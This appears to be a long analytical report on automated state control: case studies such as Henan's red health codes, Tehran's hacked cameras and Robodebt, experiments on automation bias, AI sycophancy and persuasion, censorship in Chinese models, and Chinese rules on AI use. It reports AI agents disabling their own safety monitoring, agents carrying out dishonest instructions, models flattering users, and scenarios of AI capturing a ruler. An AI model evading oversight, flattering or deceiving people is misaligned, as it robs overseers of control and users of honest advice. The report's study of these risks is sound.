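| Russian draft register | Bans men from leaving | Offices choose whom to summon | Fourth for the ban |
| SKAI | Advises and votes | The other directors can outvote it | First, plus one vote |

The order holds fairly well for decisions that software makes or enforces by itself. These decisions are based on fixed rules and records the state already has, and they mostly affect motorists, debtors, conscripts and the poor. None of them involves choosing a minister or dividing the national budget.

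This pattern does not hold for advice. The UAE approved AI for lawmaking in April 2025, six months before AutoGov began renewing licences. It also gave its cabinet an AI adviser before the OpenAI project for permits was public. Rulers apparently see little risk in advice because they can reject it, so the four criteria matter less for advice than for software that acts alone.

Errors in the AI's advice to the cabinet may do more harm than errors in AutoGov. If AutoGov renews the wrong registration, one motorist is inconvenienced and complains, but if the cabinet's adviser leaves out the main objection to a law, ministers may pass it without knowing about the objection, and the mistake will then apply to everyone in the country.

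## Cases in which automated control was misused, failed or was penetrated

Governments announce the systems they are proud of, but failures usually become public because victims complain, an enemy boasts or a court demands documents. In the best-documented failures, officials misused a system, spies broke into it, or people designed it badly. No case on the public record shows an AI taking power over a state.

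These cases are a biased sample, so nobody can use them to estimate how often automated control fails. People who lose money or freedom have a reason to complain, but a man whose name an official has quietly deleted from a military draft register does not. Intelligence services rarely reveal that they have broken into a system while they still have access to it. Successes are also hard to see, because protests that surveillance prevented don't make the news. A successful AI takeover might also leave few traces.

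### Red codes for bank customers in Henan

During the pandemic, a phone app in China gave each person a health code, usually green, yellow or red. People showed it at stations, shops and offices, and often also scanned a QR code at the entrance that recorded their visit. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, someone with a red code might be unable to travel, enter public places or even leave home. Officially, only infected people and their close contacts received a red code, according to the Chinese news site Sixth Tone.

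In April 2022 four small banks in Henan province stopped letting customers withdraw their savings. Some customers planned to gather in the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, on 13 June to demand their money, and that day many found their health codes had turned red. The state-run Global Times reported that one man's code changed after he scanned a QR code for a Zhengzhou station exit that someone had shared in a chat group. A woman's code turned red although she had not left her home in Luohe, another city in the province.

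Zhengzhou's Communist Party discipline body counted 1,317 depositors with red codes. Only 446 of them were in the city, so about two thirds had received a code for a health risk in a place where they were not present.

The investigators blamed two senior members of the city's epidemic control headquarters and three people who carried out their decision. One was a deputy secretary of the party committee that oversees the city's police and courts, and the other ran the city's Communist Youth League, according to Shine's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama*. The two officials needed a way to identify the depositors and the cooperation of people with access to the code system, but they didn't need hacking or AI.

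Guards at stations and shops then enforced the decision without knowing the reason for it. They might have hesitated to stop a pensioner who wanted her savings back, but they had no reason to let someone with a red code through.

This was misuse by insiders, and it harmed the government by giving people a reason to doubt every red code, including the medically correct ones. People who suspect that officials use the codes for politics have a motive to avoid scanning them, which makes the system worse at tracing infections. Lei Zhenglong, a national health official, responded that the codes should be used only to control the epidemic, China Daily reported.

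The discipline body said that the two officials "decided without authorisation", according to Asia Financial. This may be true, but a city body investigating city officials has an obvious reason to limit the blame to two people. On 8 July, a little over two weeks after the punishments, *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan’s Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again* (Feng, 2022) reported that some depositors had red codes once more.

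If the two officials really did act alone, their superiors had no internal system to warn them. The investigation began after depositors' complaints had spread widely on social media, and China's censors often delete such complaints.

### The protests before the end of zero-covid

Health codes also caused anger even when nobody abused them. China's policy was to stop every outbreak, so officials accepted many false alarms to miss as few infections as possible. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that people had to quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal.

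Suppose an infected man spends an hour in a shopping centre with 2,000 other people and infects four of them. If officials turn everyone's code red, they confine 1,996 healthy people. If they confine only the 100 people who were on the same floor as him, they may miss one or two infections. An official who could lose his job over a single missed case will choose the first option. He does so because of the policy, though the software makes it easy.

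In October 2022 banners attacking the "dictator" appeared on a bridge in Beijing. On 24 November a fire in an apartment block in Ürümqi killed ten people, and many Chinese blamed lockdown barriers for slowing the rescue. Protests followed in several cities, where demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper, which gave the censors no forbidden words to look for. On 7 December the government announced its broadest easing of Covid rules since the pandemic began.

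Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute much of the anger to the rigidity of "AI-enforced control", which probably puts too much of the blame on the software. Barriers, mass testing and closed businesses would have angered people even if every red code had been medically correct, and nobody has measured how much the codes added. The government also had other reasons to change course, including the economic strain that Anastasopoulos and Lian mention.

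The software may have had a less direct effect by helping the government continue an unpopular policy until anger had spread across the country. Without the software, officials would have needed far more people to check papers and trace contacts, and the government might have had to give up the policy sooner. But the government might equally have replaced the codes with longer lockdowns, which would have angered people sooner.

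The government had not become so dependent on the codes that it could not stop using them. The December measures ended code checks in most public places at once. This was easy because the government no longer wanted the task done. A police force that gave up a system for finding suspects would still need another way to find them.

The damage to the regime was limited. It had to abandon a policy it had defended for almost three years, but its leaders kept power, and the police later detained some of the protesters.

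### Israel and Tehran's traffic cameras

In Iran, outsiders turned a surveillance system against the government that ran it. On 28 February 2026, at the start of a joint US-Israeli war on Iran, an Israeli airstrike killed Ali Khamenei, the country's supreme leader since 1989, and several of his top security officials. Days later the Financial Times reported that Israel had hacked nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras years earlier. Iran's government is believed to use these cameras to identify and pursue protesters (Berman, 2026, *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination*).

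The News' *Israel hacked Tehran cameras, telco systems to hit Khamenei* (2026), which reproduces much of the Financial Times report, describes roughly this procedure:

1. The hackers encrypted the cameras' pictures and sent them to servers in Tel Aviv and southern Israel.
2. One camera near Khamenei's compound showed where the bodyguards and drivers of senior officials parked their own cars.
3. Algorithms added each guard's address, working hours and route to work, and the official he usually protected.
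4. Analysts could then use the guards' movements to estimate where the officials were.

Until recently, analysts struggled to watch so much video. According to The Irish Times' *AI spying tools unnerve Putin as surveillance risks mount* (2026), newer AI lets them search it in ordinary language for, say, a car that has passed the same spot several times. Iran had hacked cameras in Israel too, but it got less out of them because it could not process the continuous video.

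The cameras were one of hundreds of sources. Israel had also penetrated Iran's mobile phone networks, and the CIA had a human source whose information was more concrete than the camera footage. During the attack, Israel disrupted about a dozen phone towers so that nobody could warn the guards. Khamenei also made the strike possible by meeting his officials above ground. One of the newspaper's sources said Khamenei had two bunkers that Israel's bombs could not have reached. Israeli officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that their services had already been monitoring gatherings of Khamenei and his closest advisers and did not depend on a single breakthrough.

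The cameras may have been most valuable for checking the other sources, since a camera and a human agent are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason.

The account of the hacking relies on two anonymous people. *Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent* (Kang and Mednick, 2026), an Associated Press report, also cites two anonymous sources, an intelligence official and a person briefed on the operation. They could be the same two people. Israeli officials have an interest in making their intelligence services look all-seeing, and crediting the cameras could help protect human agents.

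There were public signs that Iran's cameras were insecure long before the strike that killed Khamenei. In 2021 an exile group leaked footage from cameras in Tehran's Evin prison, and in 2022 another group claimed to have hacked more than 5,000 cameras around the city. In September 2025 Mahmoud Nabavian, a senior member of parliament, said that all the cameras at Iran's intersections were "in the hands of Israel". There is therefore strong evidence that the cameras were insecure, but much weaker evidence about how much they contributed to Khamenei's death.

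Iran's reasons for leaving the cameras running after such warnings are less clear. Sanctions make it difficult for Iran to buy up-to-date equipment, and pirated software is common there, so securing the whole network would have been slow. Switching the cameras off instead would have deprived the police of their view of the streets during a period of repeated protests.

This case shows one of the four sources of vulnerability, the leverage of outsiders. The intruders helped to kill the ruler by watching, without having to change any data or give any orders. But this did not give them control of the state he had led. The next day, the Revolutionary Guards, the force that protects the Islamic Republic, were sending threatening text messages to the public.

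Russia's government took notice. Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Russia had shut down parts of a special camera system that protects Vladimir Putin, according to The Irish Times. The security services switched it back on after engineers had tried to seal it off from the internet. Sealing off a network makes a break-in harder, but one disloyal insider can still compromise it, as the security engineer Paul Marrapese told Kang and Mednick. The precaution did not cover the nearly 300,000 cameras that watch the rest of Moscow. A Ukrainian hacker said cameras in the city, even around the Kremlin, were still "regularly hacked".

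### Hijab enforcement and the uprising of January 2026

Iran's government also uses cameras and phones to make women cover their hair. People vetted by the state use an app called Nazer to report women they see without a hijab. If the woman is in a car, the system sends the registered owner a text message threatening to impound the car. The UN Human Rights Council's *Consolidated findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2026) describe a message sent in May 2025 to a woman the police had identified without a hijab for the fifth time. The message gave her 48 hours to arrange for the police to impound her car for two weeks.

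Some of the messages were probably mistakes. Several women received one when they had not left home. Other messages went to male relatives and gave no time, place or evidence.

Many women still go out without a hijab. The government has confiscated their cars and closed cafés that serve them, but it has also held back a harsher hijab law that parliament passed. In May 2025 the speaker of parliament said that the Supreme National Security Council had told parliament in writing not to put the law into force for now.

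Officials in Isfahan province reported more than 97,500 public warnings about the hijab during the new year holidays of March 2025. If each had led to a police case that took two hours, the province would have needed about 1,700 officers working eight hours a day for two weeks. Police could therefore have had too many alarms to handle even if all of them were correct. This differs from the search for rare dissidents, in which police waste time on false alarms.

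Camera surveillance may have deterred some women from going without a hijab, but the UN investigators did not measure how many. It clearly did not deter enough women to restore the rule.

Surveillance did not prevent a national uprising in Iran either. Protests over the economy began on 28 December 2025 and spread to all 31 provinces, and protesters came to demand fundamental change. On the evening of 8 January the government cut off the internet, mobile phones and landlines. The next day the National Security Council reportedly ordered the security forces to crack down "without any restraint", according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026). Witnesses in and around Tehran saw security forces fire rifles and heavy machine guns at crowds.

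The government reported 3,117 deaths, including members of the security forces. A human rights organisation that the UN investigators consider credible estimated more than 7,000, and others estimated more than 30,000. Iran International (2026) reported that Mai Sato, a UN expert, said neither the official figure nor the estimates in the tens of thousands could be verified.

*Eyes of Iran* (Abdelilah and Métézeau, 2026) shows from leaked contracts that Iranian companies had bought FindFace, a Russian face recognition program, for Iran's security services. A 2021 contract covered live identification on 200 cameras. Another version of FindFace searches recorded video, so the police can film a crowd and make arrests weeks later. Nima Fatemi, an Iranian security researcher, assumes that the authorities used FindFace in January but could not confirm it. By mid-February they had arrested more than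 50,000 people, according to one estimate, though nothing shows how many of them the software had identified.

Facial recognition seems to have made some protests in Chinese cities less likely before 2020, but most of those protests were small and local. Cameras frighten people who expect to be among the few the police can identify and punish. They probably frighten people less when millions are in the streets. Many of the Iranian protesters also covered their faces or smashed the cameras.

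The Islamic Republic survived the uprising because armed men were willing to shoot, unlike the Romanian soldiers who stopped fighting for Ceaușescu. Its cameras then put some of those men in danger. During the December protests the authorities installed new cameras to watch the crowds. A regional official told the Financial Times that Israel hacked these too. The pictures helped Israel work out who belonged to the Basij, a paramilitary force that the regime uses against protesters. The Irish Times reported that in March Israel could recognise Basij checkpoints even though many of the men had stopped wearing their camouflage jackets.

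### Robodebt in Australia

Democracies also automate badly. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's government used a scheme known as Robodebt to recover what it believed were welfare overpayments. The software took a person's yearly income from the tax office, divided it by 26 and assumed the person had earned that average every fortnight.

A waiter might have earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the other half. His income for the year would have been A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would have applied that average to the fortnights when he earned nothing and calculated that he owed money. He would then have had to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips several years old.

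The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. The scheme caused great distress, and families linked several suicides to it. The government later paid large sums in refunds and compensation, but the scheme never threatened the state.

The mistake in the formula was easy to see, and the government was warned repeatedly. Its lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. Newspapers began reporting false debts in late 2016, and in 2017 a member of an administrative tribunal ruled repeatedly that an average could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed against those rulings nor stopped the scheme. It gave up only in November 2019, when it faced a test case in the Federal Court. In 2023 a royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to summon witnesses, concluded that Robodebt had been "neither fair nor legal".

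Harari argues that democracies are harder to capture because many institutions can object. Institutions in Australia did object, but the scheme ended only after about three years of public criticism. In Zhengzhou, by contrast, the discipline body announced its punishments just nine days after the depositors' codes turned red.

The comparison makes Zhengzhou's response look better than it was, because punishing five people is much easier than ending a national programme. The two investigations also had different powers. The royal commission questioned former ministers in public and published internal documents that showed who had ignored the legal advice. In Zhengzhou the party investigated its own officials, and the depositors had no independent court or inquiry to establish whether anyone more senior had approved the red codes.

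## Experiments on officials who rely on AI and on the models themselves

An AI could capture a ruler in the way Harari describes only if people accepted its advice and it misled or disobeyed them. Researchers have tested these two conditions separately, mostly on ordinary people and commercial models.

### Nine thousand people and a half-hidden aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) tested 9,000 adults for automation bias, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The Chinese and Russian samples covered only city dwellers.

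Participants learned to tell their own side's military aircraft from the enemy's by features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds, they played ten rounds, each giving them 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in training.

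Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, those who knew least about AI changed their answer about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among people with moderate knowledge and experience, then fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the overconfidence of beginners, who know enough to trust a technology but not enough to see its limits.

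The AI's advice was often right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. Most participants were poor at the task. They got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice. People who got every practice round right changed their answers 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. Officials who have stopped judging cases themselves may therefore defer more as their skills fade.

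The study adjusts for differences between countries rather than comparing them, so it does not show whether people in China or Russia defer more than people elsewhere.

### Cadets and civil servants

Soldiers might defer to AI more than civilians because they have to act quickly, or less because they have had more training. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey.

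The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. Counting only the rounds in which the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% and 18%. The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often for a thoroughly tested adviser as for a less tested one.

The cadets were better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right compared with the public's 52%. They still deferred less after the researchers adjusted for this. But the cadets had volunteered for the test and took it three years after the public did, so training may not explain the whole difference.

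Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that people distrust good advice more often than they trust bad advice. This is doubtful because the 45% probably includes many people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. They counted 1,592 rounds for the public, which is roughly the number of easier rounds in which an AI gave any advice.

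Neither experiment tested what people do when a system fails to flag a threat. This could be the worse error for a ruler, because an officer who sees no flag beside a plotter's name never has to decide whether to trust the system.

Overruling a machine can also be a mistake. Kahn and colleagues write that in 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes rejected their system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner as civilian and shot it down. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the American bail judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it (cited in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, 2025). A ruler who orders officials to follow good software may get better decisions on average, but he also loses the judgment of the few, 10% in the bail study, who could tell when the software was wrong.

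The best evidence on working officials comes from a democracy. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. People were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, members of the public followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype. The civil servants did not, perhaps because they were wary after a recent scandal in which the Dutch tax office, partly with the help of an algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud.

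No published experiment appears to test whether officials, police officers or judges in an authoritarian state follow wrong advice from AI. *Enhancing Citizen-Government Communication with AI* (2025) surveyed 214 Chinese civil servants, but it asked them to rate the quality of AI-assisted replies to citizens, which does not test whether they would notice a wrong one.

### Whether fear of blame makes officials defer

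Officials who fear blame could use the AI as an excuse or avoid relying on it in case it is wrong. The choice probably depends on which mistakes their superiors punish.

Suppose that software flags a man as a threat and an officer must either detain or clear him. Call the officer's own estimate that the man is dangerous *p*, the penalty for detaining a harmless person *a* and the penalty for clearing a dangerous one *c*. Clearing him is the safer choice for the officer only if

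*p* < *a* / (*a* + *c*).

If detaining a harmless person and clearing a dangerous one carry the same penalty, an officer protecting his career will clear anyone who is probably harmless. If the penalty for clearing a dangerous person is 99 times larger, he will detain anyone he thinks has more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. In Xinjiang the penalty for detaining a harmless person was close to zero by comparison, so officers had little reason to clear anyone.

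The software can change both penalties. An officer who follows it can blame the flag if the man turns out to be harmless, which lowers *a*. Overruling the software leaves a record, which raises *c*. Blaming the machine can work, at least with strangers in a laboratory. In the experiment reported in *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022), people who had delegated a harmful decision to a machine escaped punishment more easily than people who had delegated it to another person.

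Kahn and colleagues note that people also tend to blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. When software imposes a travel ban unless an officer cancels it, leaving the ban in place counts as inaction, which gives the officer another reason not to cancel it.

But reliance on AI can look bad too. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* points out that a worker who always follows AI may seem lazy, while one who rarely does may seem resistant to new technology. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research showing that people are reluctant to let machines make morally serious decisions about others. That study let participants decline AI help altogether, which a Chinese judge who must consult the court's AI cannot do.

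The formula suggests that frightened officials will defer to software that accuses a petitioner but not to software that accuses a general, because a wrongly accused general can punish them. In Harari's scenario, the AI has to get rid of a defence minister, so evidence that village police act on software's flags would be a poor guide to whether anyone would carry out an order to remove the minister.

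Kahn and colleagues think early reports that Israeli analysts had only seconds to check each of Lavender's targets were probably wrong. In their view, the way the system was used reflected how much certainty commanders required before a strike. They add that if procedures require soldiers to trust an AI more than its accuracy justifies, the people who wrote them are at fault.

### Flattery without fear

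Sycophancy is the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who received flattering advice about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. This group also rated the answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

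Such an adviser would recreate the dictator's dilemma. Suppose that half of a ruler's plans are good, and that his AI approves all of the good ones and 80% of the bad ones. Out of 100 plans it approves 90, of which 50 are good, so its approval raises the chance that a plan is good only from 50% to 56%. If the ruler believes that the AI approves only 10% of bad plans, he will put the chance at 91%.

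A ruler may also be less suspicious of a flattering model than of a flattering minister, since he knows the model has no career to protect.

The president can test an AI for flattery in a way he can't test his ministers. An aide could give the AI the same plan in two separate conversations, once as the president's idea and once as a rival's, and compare the answers. But if the AI rates the plan highly only when it is presented as the president's, the aide has to give him the bad news. The engineers who adjust the model have the same problem, since few of them would want to give the palace a version that rates his war plan as foolish.

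These results come from models released by 2025, and developers can choose to reduce flattery. But a newer model would not remove users' preference for flattering answers.

### How far AI can change people's minds

To steer a ruler, an AI adviser would need to persuade him of things he doesn't already believe. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. The models persuaded people mainly by supplying a lot of information quickly. Where these methods made a model more persuasive, they also made its claims less accurate.

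Tailoring arguments to each person mattered much less. This is some evidence against the idea that an AI could capture a ruler by learning his weaknesses, although the models in the study had far less information about their users than an adviser would have after years of private conversations.

AI can also be better than people at arguing for something false. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), an AI model and paid human persuaders tried to persuade people to choose particular quiz answers. The AI succeeded more often, whether it argued for the right answer or a wrong one.

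AI advice can influence people's decisions even when they don't follow it completely. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 400 employed South Koreans each received one of two AI recommendations for investing their pensions, one cautious and one aggressive. Both were based on the same information about the products. About 37% of the difference between the recommendations carried through to people's final choices. At that rate, if one version had recommended 80% in shares and the other 40%, the final portfolios would have differed by about 15 percentage points.

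A ruler who discounted his AI's advice that heavily would probably consider himself independent. But if the advice on every budget and appointment were biased in the same direction, it could still change policy substantially over several years. The experiment covered a single decision, so it cannot show whether people would eventually notice such a bias and correct for it.

### What Chinese models leave out

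Flattery and persuasion depend on the user, but a model can mislead everyone who uses it if its developer removed information. Ryan and colleagues tested this with 160 politically sensitive images, including photographs of the Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong demonstrations and Communist Party leaders. They added three control groups of images that should not have caused trouble. They asked four Chinese and two American models to describe each image and explain its likely meaning, in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and ran each test three times.

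The results depended heavily on which company ran the model.

| Model | Where it ran | Sensitive images it described |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Alibaba's Singapore-based service | Fewer than 30% |
| Qwen | An American provider | 98% in English, 80% in simplified Chinese, 65% in traditional Chinese |
| GLM | Z.AI's Singapore-based service | None of party leaders or Uyghur protests, and fewer than 30% on five other topics |
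| GLM | An American provider | Nearly all |
| Ernie, DeepSeek, ChatGPT and Gemini | American servers | Nearly all |

Many of the refusals disappeared when another company ran the same model, so Alibaba's service seems to have applied an extra filter to questions and answers. The refusals that remained in Chinese probably come from the model itself. Alibaba's filter was crude, blocking 15% of the images in a control group that mainly showed protests unrelated to China, such as those by Indian farmers in 2020.

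Some answers looked complete but left out the main point. The Chinese models tended not to mention the military crackdown when describing images of Tiananmen. When Ryan and colleagues showed Qwen a graph of China's infant mortality in the 20th century, its answer in simplified Chinese emphasised famine and medical shortages during the Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrialisation campaign. Its English answer blamed policy decisions such as forced collectivisation and unrealistic production quotas, and noted that they had killed millions.

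Some gaps in the models' answers have causes other than Chinese censorship. ChatGPT also failed to name the former president Hu Jintao, probably because of its privacy rules, while the Chinese model GLM identified him. The DeepSeek version may have been too small to recognise what some images meant.

### Whether censorship blinds the officials too

China's national standard for generative AI requires models to refuse at least 95% of questions on forbidden topics. An accompanying test set treats a question about how citizens can lawfully criticise government policy as a violation. A model that passes is safer for the party to release to the public, but it may be less useful to an official who wants to know why a policy is failing.

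This hardly matters for much government work. A model can send a complaint about rubbish to the right department without any information about what happened in 1989. It would matter more to an official who asked why villagers were protesting or what had gone wrong in an earlier campaign. An analyst who read only Qwen's Chinese account of the Great Leap Forward could conclude that the government should have stocked more medicine.

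Senior officials can probably avoid the problem. A security agency could run a model on its own servers without the outer filter, as the American providers did, or retrain it to answer forbidden questions. Qwen's answers suggest that some of the missing information is still in the model. A Chinese official might get a fuller account of his country's history by asking in English.

A township office that uses an ordinary commercial model is less likely to have these options. If its staff draft reports with that model, its omissions can reach senior officials, and a minister with an uncensored AI would still be summarising censored reports. Ryan and colleagues tested the models rather than the officials who use them, so nobody knows how often this happens.

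Refusals may do less harm than omissions. An official who gets an error message knows that something is missing and can ask a colleague, while one who gets a fluent but incomplete answer has no reason to look further.

A ruler may need an uncensored model most when dealing with elite politics. Ryan and colleagues showed Baidu's Ernie images of senior officials who had suddenly lost their posts under Xi. When asked in English, Ernie declined to describe them. In simplified Chinese, it gave an answer in line with the official position, and in traditional Chinese, it mentioned the reported suicide of a general under investigation. A model that withholds such information depending on the script of the question would be of little use to a leader worried about his generals.

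### Whether models obey

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring while carrying out routine tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The incidents show that an agent can weaken the controls on it without being told to. They do not show that the agents wanted power, and OpenAI has no satisfying explanation for them.

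Excessive obedience may be the more common problem. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people instruct either human or AI agents to do tasks that rewarded cheating. The AI agents were far more likely than the human ones to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Safeguards reduced this mainly when they explicitly prohibited cheating on the particular task.

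The result suggests that a ruler, or a plotter who got hold of the same software, would meet fewer refusals from software than from officials. That fits the argument of *AI-Enabled Coups* better than Harari's, although cheating in an experiment is very different from shooting at a crowd.

### From the laboratory to the ruler's office

The participants in the aircraft test had a guide showing them what to look for. A president who hears that his defence minister is plotting has no such guide, which should make him more dependent on advice than they were. But he also has other advisers, a great deal to lose and often a suspicious nature, all of which should reduce that dependence. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

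Short experiments may also underestimate how much people come to trust a system. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. Officials might therefore believe a security system's false report of a coup if its previous 200 reports, all on minor matters, had been right.

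The evidence on models has a similar gap. Researchers have measured flattery, persuasion and disobedience separately, usually in a single conversation or task. No published test comes close to showing whether an AI could combine them for years while rival officials looked for mistakes, as it would have to do to take over a state.

A government could measure how much its officials defer to AI. Airport security services insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether staff notice them. An interior ministry could similarly add people it knows are harmless to a list of suspects and count how many its officers clear. But if officers have arrest quotas, the ministry would first have to convince them that they could safely clear someone, and they would then behave differently than usual.

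## Rules that authoritarian governments set for their own use of AI

Since 2022, China has issued several rules telling officials not to defer to AI. These rules give some idea of what China's leaders fear, since they would seldom forbid things they think will never happen. But the texts are public, and some were written partly for foreign readers, so they may not reflect those fears accurately.

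### Judges and their software

*Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), issued by China's Supreme People's Court, contains the firmest rule against delegating decisions to AI. Under article 5, AI may not replace judges however far the technology advances, and judges may use its results only for reference. Whoever decides the case remains responsible for the decision. Users may decline the software's help or stop using it at any time.

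Earlier that year, though, Xu Jianfeng of the same court had said that judges had to give written reasons for any rejection of the AI's advice. The court may have wanted to end this requirement, but it is unclear whether judges now feel free to reject the advice.

Making judges responsible for rulings gives them a reason to check the AI, because they can't blame it for a bad one. But article 10 encourages courts to develop software that warns of unusual rulings, looks for irregularities and helps prevent corruption. A judge may therefore set off a warning by rejecting a recommended sentence, but probably won't by accepting a bad one, because the sentence will look normal.

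The court may have been protecting its own authority as much as guarding against AI. In *China’s court AI reaches every corner of justice system*, Stephen Chen quoted a Chinese law professor who warned of "the erosion of judicial power by technology companies and capital". The Communist Party can control judges by appointing and disciplining them, and it would lose some of that control if a supplier's software decided cases.

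The opinion is judicial policy rather than a statute, and it covers only the courts. Police and prosecutors also use AI, and China has no dedicated legislation on AI in criminal proceedings, according to the University of Oxford's *AI Justice Atlas*. Even a judge who decides a case herself may therefore rely on a case file that police software helped to put together.

### The fear that AI could seize control

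TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, listed 26 risks in its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). The last is that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to "seize control from humans". The framework's summary table lists only one technical measure against this risk, which is for government departments and other important users to have good emergency controls.

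The advice to government users is more practical and includes sensible precautions against dependence. Users should avoid relying completely on AI for decisions, record each time people reject an AI decision, and study the disagreements. They should also be able to return quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident.

Suppose an office handles 2,000 applications a month with software that gets 5% of them wrong. Staff who catch every mistake will reject about 100 of the software's decisions each month. If the log records only three rejections, staff are either not checking or afraid to disagree. But the office can't know the error rate unless experienced people judge a sample of applications without the software. The log is meant to measure checking, but it could also discourage it, because managers can see which employees disagree most.

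TC260 also recommends emergency drills. Switching off the software for a day and trying to work without it would be a good test of an office's dependence, but the framework doesn't recommend that kind of drill.

In 2025 TC260 moved concern about losing control of AI from the end of a list to the framework's governing principles. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes the revised scenario, in which AI makes a sudden leap in intelligence and then starts to gather resources and power. A commentary on the internet regulator's website linked the new principle to threats to human survival. Sheehan and Singer (2025) also see growing concern about loss of control in the revised framework, in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*.

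TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the principle and adds an appendix on AI agents. In the preface, the committee warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement and that people may be unable to foresee or control where this leads.

The first framework was meant to promote a Chinese initiative on global AI governance and to build consensus with other governments. But the guidance is probably also meant for use within China, because foreign readers alone would have little need for advice on recording rejected decisions.

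Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of "loss of control" in Chinese writing on AI. It distinguishes two meanings. A machine may stop following rules or human wishes, or people may lose the ability to manage it. The red health codes in Zhengzhou fit neither meaning, because the software did what two officials wanted.

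None of the frameworks is binding. The law scholar Wen Yuheng explained in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that version 3.0 is guidance, although regulators can use it as a standard for assessing companies. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, guided the drafting. Companies therefore have good reason to follow it, but a police force has less because the standard is mainly for companies.

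### What government offices may use language models for

In October 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China and the country's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, issued the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* as a "basic reference" for government departments. The guidelines list 13 uses, including answering the public's questions, drafting documents and assessing policies. Under the guidelines, models can also help law enforcement officers find leads, look up precedents and decide how to handle a case. Promoting officials and dividing the budget are not on the list, which fits the prediction that rulers will automate these tasks late.

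Under the guidelines, the models should have a "supportive" role. Departments must display warnings about the models' limits, label their output and regularly audit the logs. The guidelines mention manual review, automatic filtering and comparing several models as safeguards against false answers. They seem to let departments choose among these, so a department might check one model against another that shares its flaws instead of having a person review the answers.

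The guidelines are vaguer than the court about who is to blame for errors. They require departments to divide safety duties among those who handle data, train models and use them, but they don't make anyone in particular responsible for a wrong output, and they include no penalties. Suppose an inspector fines a restaurant owner because a model flagged the restaurant for breaking a rule that was repealed last year. The inspector could blame the office that maintains the database, and that office could blame the province that supplied the model.

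Many offices will share a model, because county governments are in principle supposed to use the models and computing power of the government above them. Mainland China has 31 provincial-level governments and more than 2,800 counties and similar units. If every province ran one model for all its counties, a single bad update would reach about 90 counties on average. The regulator reasonably wants to avoid the security problems of many small systems, but when a shared model does fail, the failure affects more offices.

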